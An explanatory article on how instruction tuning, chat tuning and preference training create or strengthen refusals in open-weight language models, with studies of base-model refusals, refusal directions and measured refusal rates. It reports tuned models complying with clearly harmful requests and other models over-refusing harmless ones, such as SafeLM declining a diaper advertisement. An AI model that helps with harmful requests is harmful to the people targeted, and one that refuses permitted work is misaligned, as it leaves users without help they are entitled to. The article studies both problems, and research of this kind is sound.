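# Instruction and Chat Tuning as a Source of Built-in Safety in Open Language Models

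## What instruction tuning and chat tuning do to a language model

A large language model is first trained to predict text, using an enormous amount of raw text. Instruction tuning and chat tuning then turn it into an assistant that answers questions, keeps to a format and declines some requests. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Chat tuning adds conversations and judgements about which of two answers is better. Both are part of post-training, which covers all training after the first round and also includes some newer methods.

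Tuning matters most in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo. The download doesn't include the filters or monitoring that a company might run around its own chatbot. If the downloaded model refuses to help with a fraud, the refusal has to come from its parameters, usually as a result of tuning.

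### A base model continues text

During pretraining, a language model is trained on a huge quantity of text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. This procedure doesn't specify that questions should be answered. Questions on the web often appear in lists, so a base model can reasonably predict that a question will be followed by more questions.

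*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares a model's output before and after post-training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, the same base model after post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. OpenAI's GPT-3 behaved much like the Llama base model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments.

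After instruction tuning, a model tends to respond to a text rather than continue it. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of existing texts to continue. The base models did so, but the instruction-tuned ones tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve and would summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to add an explicit instruction to continue writing.

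The rest of this section uses one harmful request as an example: "Write an email that gets pensioners to hand over their bank details." A base model might produce the email, a second request like it, or a newspaper article about fraud, depending on which kinds of text tend to follow words like these.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training normally opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. For one request and one example answer, the quantity that training makes as small as possible (the loss) is

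$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the request and y for the example answer, which has T tokens. y_t is the answer's t-th token, and y_{<t} is everything in the answer before it. π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so the minus sign gives an improbable token a large loss. Lambert points out that pretraining uses the same loss. The main difference is that the sum now covers only the answer, so the model learns to write replies rather than imitate users.

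For the scam email, the developer's safety data would include an example refusal, such as "I can't help with tricking people out of their bank details. If you want to protect a relative from emails like this, I can list the warning signs." SFT raises the probability of each of those words after that request. With enough varied examples, the model will also refuse requests that are not in the data, though only testing can show how far this extends.

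The formula has no term for safety. If the example answer were a scam email, the same loss would train the model to write scam emails. Even if the data contained no harmful requests, SFT would still train the model to generally do what users ask.

### Preference training: RLHF and DPO

SFT shows the model only answers to copy, while preference training also shows it answers to avoid. Each preference example is a pair of answers to one request, with the better one labeled. For the scam email, the preferred answer could be the refusal above and the rejected answer the finished email. In a second pair, the same refusal might be preferred to a bare "I can't answer that." A good dataset also contains pairs in which the preferred answer helps and the rejected one refuses, for requests such as "How do I warn my grandmother about scam emails?"

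In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use such pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a request and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of people preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. The assistant model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. In symbols, training looks for the model that maximises

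$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward r over requests x and the model's own answers y. The second term penalizes drift from a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model. D_KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty like this, the model can learn to produce odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

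Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same target without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the problem above. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that everything adds up to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: the reward is β times the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the request. Both answers in a pair share the request, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the pairs and the two models:

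$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. Each fraction compares the probability of a whole answer under the model in training with its probability under the reference model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 averages over the dataset.

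The two models start out identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the refusal about 150 times as probable as before and the scam email about 150 times less probable. One logarithm has then risen by about 5 and the other has fallen by about 5, so the bracket comes to 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. Over an answer of 100 tokens, a factor of 150 is a shift of roughly 5% per token.

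Rafailov and colleagues describe the update as raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one, most strongly where the model still ranks the pair wrongly. In practice, according to Lambert, the probability of both answers often falls, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability may go to answers that appear in none of the pairs, and nobody knows very well how this affects behaviour. This is a concern for safety training because the loss only compares the refusal with the scam email and leaves open what else the model might write.

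### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

The newest standard stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model only when a program can confirm that its answer is right, as with a sum or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the method and published a complete open recipe that uses it after SFT and then DPO. A request for a scam email would not normally come up at this stage, because it has no correct answer to check. The stage's effect on refusals is a side effect of changing parameters that refusals also depend on.

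In the largest Tülu 3 model, the side effects on safety look small. Its average over six safety tests was 87.7 after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. During DPO, its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies, rose from 30.4 to 49.8. Shifts of one or two points in a single model may be noise. Still, the safety score was highest after SFT, which only trains the model to imitate good answers, and that is surprising given how much attention RLHF gets.

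Some training recipes reintroduce harmful requests in the final stage. DeepSeek's R1, as Lambert describes it, finished with reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with general preference rewards. In such a stage, the model would write several replies to the scam request, a reward model would score a clear refusal high and a finished email low, and the update would make the refusal more likely.

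Developers increasingly ignore the conventional order of stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for OLMo 2, but SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a further alignment stage for the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. One version of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Llama 2 went through five rounds of RLHF. By late 2026, developers had built several large open models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, each by training a set of specialist models and then distilling them into one.

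### InstructGPT and the helpful-and-harmless models

Two projects from 2022 established this method, and they differed in what they asked people to reward. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts, training a reward model on people's rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

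Training made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Labellers were instructed during training to put helpfulness first when a user asked for something potentially harmful. The researchers said that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it mostly followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when instructed to be toxic, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

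At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of comparisons. In one, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which training then treated as the rejected answer. The core dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. The two goals conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on a mixture could handle both. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same company, reports that RLHF made the assistants follow instructions better. It also reports that the assistant trained on both kinds of data was significantly more harmless than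 the one trained by the same method on helpfulness data alone, so the difference came from the data.

Bai and colleagues also ran into the drawbacks of refusals early on. Many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. They argue persuasively that a model can score well on harmful prompts just by recognising and declining them, which is far easier to learn than being useful. Their data made this worse, because workers marked the worst reply and never showed what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

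### The chat template

Before a user's words reach a tuned model, software wraps them in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers that show who is speaking. There are usually three roles: system for background instructions from whoever runs the model, user for the person's messages, and assistant for the replies. The input ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates text until it produces the marker that closes the turn, and the software stops. Templates differ between model families, and the right one comes as a small piece of code with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

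A base model has to learn how to answer in a chat. In an exercise by Lambert, readers tune a small OLMo 2 base model on example answers. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers briefly and stops.

Tuned behaviour also depends on the template, because the x in both loss functions is the request inside its wrapping. Training therefore raises the probability of a refusal after the markers and the request together. The model often refuses in other formats too, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports tests of Llama models that were further trained on school mathematics. Their safety had worsened with every template tested, and chat-style templates were generally safer than plain-text ones. Because of the extra training, this is only indirect evidence about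 models as their developers release them. Still, it means that a safety score applies to a model and template together, and that someone who runs a downloaded model with the wrong template may get a less careful assistant without noticing.

### Built-in safety and system-level safeguards

A company that hosts its own model can stop the scam email at several points. It can filter both the request and the reply, and it can find and close accounts that send many such requests. It can also add rules to the system message and rewrite them the same day if something goes wrong. These are all system-level safeguards, which are outside the model's parameters.

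A downloaded model has none of these safeguards unless the person hosting it installs them. A bank that runs an open model for its customers will probably add filters, but a fraudster won't. The developer also can't add safeguards later to copies that are already on other people's machines. The model's own refusals are therefore one layer among several in a hosted service, but they may be the only one in an open model. This is why built-in safety, the safe behaviour that comes with the parameters, matters. It has limits, because anyone who can leave out a filter can also train the model further.

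### Measuring refusals, and why one number misleads

The harmful compliance rate, also called the violation rate or attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. The false refusal rate, also called over-refusal, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

Both depend on labeling thousands of replies, which is now usually done by a judge model. The judge is a language model that receives the request, the reply and a set of criteria, and returns a label such as refusal, safe answer or harmful help. The evaluators then count the labels. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, tested 24 models on five safety benchmarks and used language models to score four of the benchmarks. One of the four, XSTest, mixes safe and unsafe prompts, so it can detect needless refusals as well as harmful help.

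The label "safe answer" is needed because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful, such as a reply to the scam request that explains how pensioners can recognise such emails. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% therefore doesn't give the harmful compliance rate. Replies from base models are even harder to label. A base model may respond to a request with three more requests, and different judges may label that reply differently.

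Developers themselves have reported little of this. Kaiyom and colleagues looked for results on their benchmarks that a model's developer or the benchmark's creators had already published. For the 13 open-weight models on their list, they found only one complete and current result, for Cohere's Command-R on one test. Comparisons between open models therefore rely heavily on outside testers.

A model can get a perfect score on either rate alone without telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It can refuse everything, for a harmful compliance rate of zero, or refuse nothing, for a false refusal rate of zero. If a model refused at random, the two rates would add up to about 100% however often it refused, so a sum well below that suggests it can tell the requests apart. For example, suppose two invented models, Heron and Wren, are each tested on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones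 that look alarming.

| | Heron (invented) | Wren (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests helped | 4 of 200 | 16 of 200 |
| Harmful compliance rate | 2% | 8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 90 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| False refusal rate | 45% | 3% |

Heron's harmful compliance rate is a quarter of Wren's, partly because Heron refuses almost half of the harmless requests. Wren is much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but a report with only the harmful compliance rate would miss this and make Heron look four times as safe. Errors by the judge can also distort the comparison. Suppose the judge catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable replies to harmful requests. Heron's measured rate then rises to about 7% and Wren's to about 13%, which shrinks the fourfold difference to less than twofold.

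Which model is preferable depends on who is asking and for what. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were harmful and 1,000 were harmless but alarming in tone, then at the rates in the table Heron would help with 2 harmful requests and refuse 450 harmless ones, while Wren would help with 8 and refuse 30. Preventing six clumsy scam emails doesn't seem worth 420 extra refusals, but preventing six recipes for a nerve agent does. The comparison is harder for an open model, because a fraudster with a private copy sends it a mix of requests that is far from average.

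## Refusals in base models before any chat tuning

Later in 2024, several open base models were found to refuse many harmful requests, although they had only learned to predict text. Earlier that year, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had stated that base models do not refuse such requests. If some refusals come from pretraining, then a chat model's safety score overstates what its tuning contributed.

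### Three base models and their chat versions

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption directly in *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research). They used three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7 billion). They compared Qwen and Gemma with the developers' own chat versions, and LLaMA 1 with Vicuna, which outside researchers had tuned on conversations with ChatGPT.

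All six models received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. A reply counted as a refusal if it started with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. The gap between 48% and 3% means the base models already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

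Refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models often read much like a chat model's. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralistic.

### Adding the refusal signal

Similar behaviour can come from different machinery, so Kissane and colleagues also looked inside the models. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Following Arditi and colleagues, they averaged the activations for 32 harmful requests and subtracted the average for 32 harmless ones:

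$$r = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} h(x_i^{\text{harmful}}) \;-\; \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} h(x_i^{\text{harmless}})$$

Here h(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer for the request x. The difference r is called the refusal direction. To induce refusals, the researchers added a multiple of r to the activations of every token at that layer while the model was writing its reply. They computed one direction from each base model and one from its chat version, and tried both on the base model. If the chat model's direction makes the base model refuse, the two models probably share at least part of a refusal mechanism.

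Adding either refusal direction made the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, close to the level of the chat models. The base models also began to refuse harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Their replies differed only slightly between the two directions. Kissane and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

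The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. Adding a direction still produced refusals, but the base model's own direction often led to what the post calls an "incompetent refusal", in which the model says it doesn't understand the request or can't do it. Tuning seems to have changed the mechanism more in this case. The cause is hard to identify because LLaMA 1 was a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, and because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies while LLaMA 1 was not.

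### Were these really base models?

Several replies to the post questioned whether the models were base models in the usual sense. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and its answers, including its refusals, soon spread across the web. A model pretrained on enough of these answers will learn to produce similar ones. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 are newer than ChatGPT, so their polished refusals may be imitations. But Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before ChatGPT's release, and LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Leaked ChatGPT text therefore explains the style of the newer models' refusals better than it explains why base models refuse at all.

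Developers also shape pretraining data on purpose. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, and one commenter guessed that this explained the refusals, because a refusal becomes a more likely continuation when most of the harmful answers are gone. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2 describes pretraining data that included instruction examples and text written by Qwen 1.5 models. Whether Qwen 1.5 had similar data isn't public. Kissane and colleagues accepted this as a limitation. The commenter later withdrew the argument because of LLaMA 1, but still suspected that filtering and leaked ChatGPT text made newer base models refuse more eloquently.

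Some researchers now deliberately add refusals to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned seriously harmful web pages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular safety reflections to the pretraining text. On one test, this method cut a base model's harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant cut them to 1.0%, all before any SFT. This kind of training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. SafeLM, the *Safety Pretraining* model, refused to use a Shakespearean style for a trip to Japan and wouldn't help with a diaper advertisement.

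### Scoring and prompt format

Counting stock phrases is a crude way to find refusals because it misses those in unusual words and wrongly includes replies like "I'm sorry, I don't understand." Kissane and colleagues read through completions as a check and expected that, if anything, they had undercounted refusals. A trained classifier gave similar results for a newer model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model refused 56.3% of unsafe prompts and 5.5% of safe prompts that look like unsafe ones.

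The prompt format is a bigger problem because a base model has no format of its own, so the experimenter has to choose one. Qwen's base model worked with the Qwen chat template, but Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the researchers changed the template slightly. For LLaMA 1, they left out Vicuna's system message, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, because it might have prompted the model to refuse.

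A follow-up test used Pythia 12B, which commenters had suggested because its pretraining dataset, the Pile, is public. The model refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare format that labelled one speaker "User" and the other "Assistant". With Vicuna's system message added in front, it refused 100%, although many of the refusals were incompetent. Nobody reported how it responded to harmless requests with that message, so it may have been refusing everything.

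One plausible explanation, also from the replies, is that a base model predicts what a particular character would say next, and in most writing an assistant who gets a criminal request declines it. One commenter pointed out that a "henchman" would be much less scrupulous. Refusals of this kind depend on the role the prompt gives the model, and anyone who runs a base model can change that role. Training on text from before ChatGPT seems to be enough to produce refusal rates from 13% (Pythia) to about half (LLaMA 1), though Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact rates.

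### Response Tuning: answers without questions

If pretraining already teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, tuning may only need to show it what a refusal looks like. An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested this idea in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* using Response Tuning, which is SFT with the requests deleted. Each training example contains only the marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by an answer. During testing, the model receives questions as usual.

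Response Tuning on the answers in Alpaca was enough to make Llama 3.1 8B a usable assistant. Human raters found 94% of the untuned model's replies unacceptable, compared with 2% after Response Tuning and 1% after ordinary instruction tuning on the same data. The untuned model could evidently already handle questions, and mostly needed training to produce an answer rather than some other kind of text.

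For the refusal experiments, An and colleagues trained models on 1,000 answers from one of three datasets plus up to 500 refusals, all without the requests. The refusals gave a reason, such as that something was illegal or would hurt animals. Comparison models trained on the same kinds of material with the requests included. A judge model then labelled the replies to four sets of harmful requests. The table gives the share refused, and its last row averages the nine combinations of three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and three datasets.

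| Base model and source of answers | Answers only, no refusals added | Answers only, 500 refusals added | Request–answer pairs, 500 refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Alpaca | 42% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LIMA | 38% | 85% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 39% | 62% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B, Dolly | 18% | 39% | 87% |
| Average of nine combinations | 30% | 64% | 86% |

A third of the training examples were refusals. Across the nine combinations, the models trained only on answers refused 64% of harmful requests and 19% of harmless ones that looked alarming, so they hadn't merely learned to refuse a third of the time. Their tuning data contained no requests, so it can't have taught them by example which ones to refuse. They must have used what they learned in pretraining, probably with help from the reasons given in the refusals.

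Models trained on pairs refused 86% of the harmful requests, 22 points more than models trained without the requests, and both had an average false refusal rate of 19%. For Mistral 7B with Dolly, most of the improvement depended on pairing. These results suggest that tuning adds a habit of refusing and helps models apply it more reliably to the right requests. Base models vary a lot in how much training they need to apply it reliably.

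Leaked chatbot text could have contributed to this result too, and no one outside can check because the developers of these models haven't published their pretraining data. An and colleagues repeated their core test on the original OLMo 7B, whose developers report no instruction data of this kind in pretraining, and say the result held.

### The last window of pretraining

Pretraining may also affect how long refusals last once tuning has taught them. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (July 2026), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro varied the last text a model is trained on before instruction tuning. They made six branches from an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained each branch on 500 million more, about 1% of the earlier total. The branches differed only in the kind of text: general web pages, web pages selected with another filter, writing about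 norms and model behaviour, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including some safety data, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs. The researchers ran the procedure three times with different random seeds. The branches looked about the same in refusals, general ability and instruction following after SFT, but differed after DPO.

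| | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused after SFT | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Points lost during DPO, average of three tests | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Points lost on AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| Points lost on BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| Points lost on the unsafe part of XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |

Both branches lost many points when trained on preference pairs that rewarded helpful answers but not refusals. However, the safety branch started slightly behind the web branch and finished about 7 points ahead. Reinforcement learning on a purely mathematical task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, had a similar effect. The web branch lost 16.9 points and the safety branch lost 6.1, although both learned the task equally well.

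Imitation of refusal phrases doesn't explain this well, because the branch trained on norms had more explicit refusal language in its training text than the safety branch and gained no consistent protection. Order also mattered: when two branches were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders, the loss on XSTest was 34.8 points with the safety text last and 50.7 with it first. The main comparison gave the same result on another small model, Pythia 1B, where the average loss was 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text.

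The effect shrinks as the extra text becomes a smaller share of pretraining. The safety branch's advantage was 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 3.0 at 504 billion tokens (too small to distinguish from chance), and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. If the share determines the effect, a developer with a 4-trillion-token model would need about 40 billion tokens of such text to match the original share, and nobody has shown that this would work.

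The safety branch also refused more harmless requests and lost about a point in general ability. A classifier that checked the replies for harmful content rather than for refusals found at most a weak difference between the branches. So the final window preserved a general tendency to refuse more than it preserved good judgement about when to refuse. Even so, the experiment raises a problem for anyone who picks a checkpoint by its scores after SFT, since two checkpoints with equal scores can lose different amounts of refusal in the next stage.

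### Does tuning create refusal or strengthen it?

The evidence that chat tuning strengthens an existing tendency to refuse comes mainly from Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, whose base models refuse more when researchers add the chat models' refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues thought that base models don't refuse, but they found that base models' activations lined up with the chat version's refusal direction on harmful prompts and not on harmless ones. Response Tuning supports the same view with new evidence from Llama 3.1 8B and further evidence from Gemma 2 9B. Both models could match refusals to harmful requests that were absent from their tuning data.

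The evidence that tuning creates refusal starts with LLaMA 1 and has grown since. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the refusal direction of the Llama 3.1 8B base model differed greatly from those of two tuned versions, and that refusals of harmful requests rose from 21% in the base model to 99% after SFT. Adding the base model's direction to Meta's tuned version made it refuse only 8% of harmless requests, whereas adding the tuned version's own direction made it refuse all of them. They report similarly poor transfer for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, which Kissane and colleagues used to argue the opposite.

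Kissane and colleagues moved the signal from the chat model to the base model, while Du and colleagues moved it from the base model to the chat model. Both results make sense if tuning builds a new signal that the base model's existing mechanisms still respond to. But Du and colleagues' transfer didn't always fail. The base direction made the Llama model tuned only with SFT refuse 85% of harmless requests, which fits poorly with their conclusion.

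The clearest evidence that tuning creates refusal comes from Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The refusal directions of the base and tuned versions of Olmo 3 7B had a cosine of 0.155, about twice the level expected by chance, and the similarity didn't grow over the last part of pretraining. The model's representation of moral content, however, formed almost completely during pretraining, and tuning rotated it once without rebuilding it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) also lists internal features specific to a chat model that respond to requests for harmful instructions or to a refusal the model has just given.

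Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "refusal" for both recognising that a request is harmful and acting on that recognition. Recognition seems to come largely from pretraining, in Olmo 3 as well as in Gemma 2. Refusing harmful requests nine times out of ten comes from tuning in every model here. "Strengthens" fairly describes what tuning did to Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, whose base models already refused in much the same way, while "creates" is closer for Olmo 3 and probably for LLaMA 1. The evidence for Llama 3.1 is mixed, because its base model could recognise harmful requests well enough for Response Tuning to work but seldom refused them.

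## Alpaca, Falcon-Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct: instruction tuning with little or no safety data

A model that can recognise a harmful request may still help with it, especially after training on thousands of examples of doing what the user asks. Several well-known open models of 2023 were instruction-tuned on data with few or no refusals, so they show how instruction tuning alone affects safety. Experiments also show that adding a small amount of safety data can make a model safer, but can also make it refuse harmless requests.

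### Instructions without refusals

An OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca, which made the dataset a cheap way to turn a base model into an assistant. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and then gave it malicious instructions, such as a request for illegal ways to make money. They read 50 of the model's answers and found 44 unsafe.

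Before any tuning, the same base model refused about half of the harmful requests in Kissane and colleagues' test. The requests and prompt formats differed, so comparing the two results doesn't measure the effect of tuning, but one would expect refusals to fall after SFT on data that contains hardly any.

The tuned model seems to have kept some ability to recognise harm. Bianchi and colleagues turned hateful or controversial instructions into questions starting with "Do you think that". The model gave fairly safe answers when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, and often disagreed with it, but was much more likely to comply when told to write a text supporting the claim.

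Some instruction data contains refusals by accident. Vicuna, for example, learned some of ChatGPT's refusals from its training conversations. Guanaco, an assistant trained on conversations written by volunteers, gave unsafe answers to 24 of the 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for the Alpaca model. Guanaco often warned that something might be illegal and then explained how to do it.

### Falcon, Mistral, MPT and Llama 2 in 2023

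Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, compared the base and tuned versions of Falcon, Mistral, MPT and Llama 2. They used adversarial prompts that encouraged bad answers in eight areas, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and factual errors. After tuning, the average attack success rate across these areas rose for Falcon and Mistral and fell for MPT and Llama 2.

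Mo and colleagues attribute the difference to the aims of the tuning. Falcon-Instruct and Mistral-Instruct were mainly trained to follow instructions, which made them more likely to follow harmful ones. MPT-chat's training data included Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, and Llama 2-Chat was trained using RLHF with a large safety component. They also suggest that training on web text introduced risks and biases into Falcon, but this explains little because the Falcon base model was trained on web text too.

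The comparison is limited evidence about refusals. Across all 19 models in the study, base and tuned, attempts to make a model endorse a stereotype, agree with a false sum or reveal private details succeeded more than 99% of the time, with almost no variation, so these three areas can't have contributed much to the differences between versions. The scores varied most for factual errors, where the average success rate was 51% with a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points, and next for toxicity, at 64% and 23 points. A model that is easily misled into a wrong quiz answer won't necessarily write a scam email. Direct harmful requests are a better test of whether tuning taught a model to refuse.

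### How often Mistral 7B Instruct refuses

The French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B in September 2023, together with a version tuned on public instruction datasets. In its launch statement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), the company called the tuned version a quick demonstration and warned that it "does not have any moderation mechanism". According to 404 Media's *260 Million AI Company Releases Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions on Murder*, Mistral added this passage later, after Paul Röttger, one of the researchers behind *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, publicised the sort of answers the model gave.

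The company's technical paper, *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), offers a partial remedy by recommending a system prompt (or system message) that tells the model to behave responsibly. With this prompt, the tuned model declined every harmful question in the paper's test. It also correctly answered a question about how to kill a Linux process (that is, stop a running program), which Llama 2 Chat 13B refused to answer when given its own system prompt. The recommended prompt slightly lowered the tuned model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, from 6.84 to 6.58.

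So the model could tell harmful questions from harmless ones well enough to refuse the harmful ones when prompted to. But the prompt is a system-level safeguard, and anyone who runs the downloaded model can leave it out.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested a later version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, alongside tuned models of similar size from three other companies. They used two sets of plainly harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and the harmless questions from XSTest, which only sound dangerous.

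| Tuned model, as released | AdvBench requests helped | MaliciousInstruct requests helped | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 69% | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13% | 25% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7% | 4% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3% | 4% | 76% |

The Mistral model complied with 69% of clearly harmful requests. It answered nearly all the harmless ones, but Qwen came within three percentage points of that rate while complying with far fewer harmful requests. In 2023, Mistral had refused every harmful request it was tested on. The difference is probably due largely to the system prompt, which this test presumably left out, although the questions and the model version had also changed.

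### Adding a few hundred safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues wanted to know how much safety data an instruction-tuned model needs. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies from an Anthropic model, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them as instructions and write safe answers, most of which were refusals. They then mixed 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 examples from Alpaca and trained a separate model on each mixture.

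Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples. Between 500 and 1,000 examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the training data, were enough to reduce the scores substantially. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns. The researchers measured harm with a scoring model they trained on human ratings and with OpenAI's moderation service. They also checked a sample of answers by hand without knowing which model wrote them.

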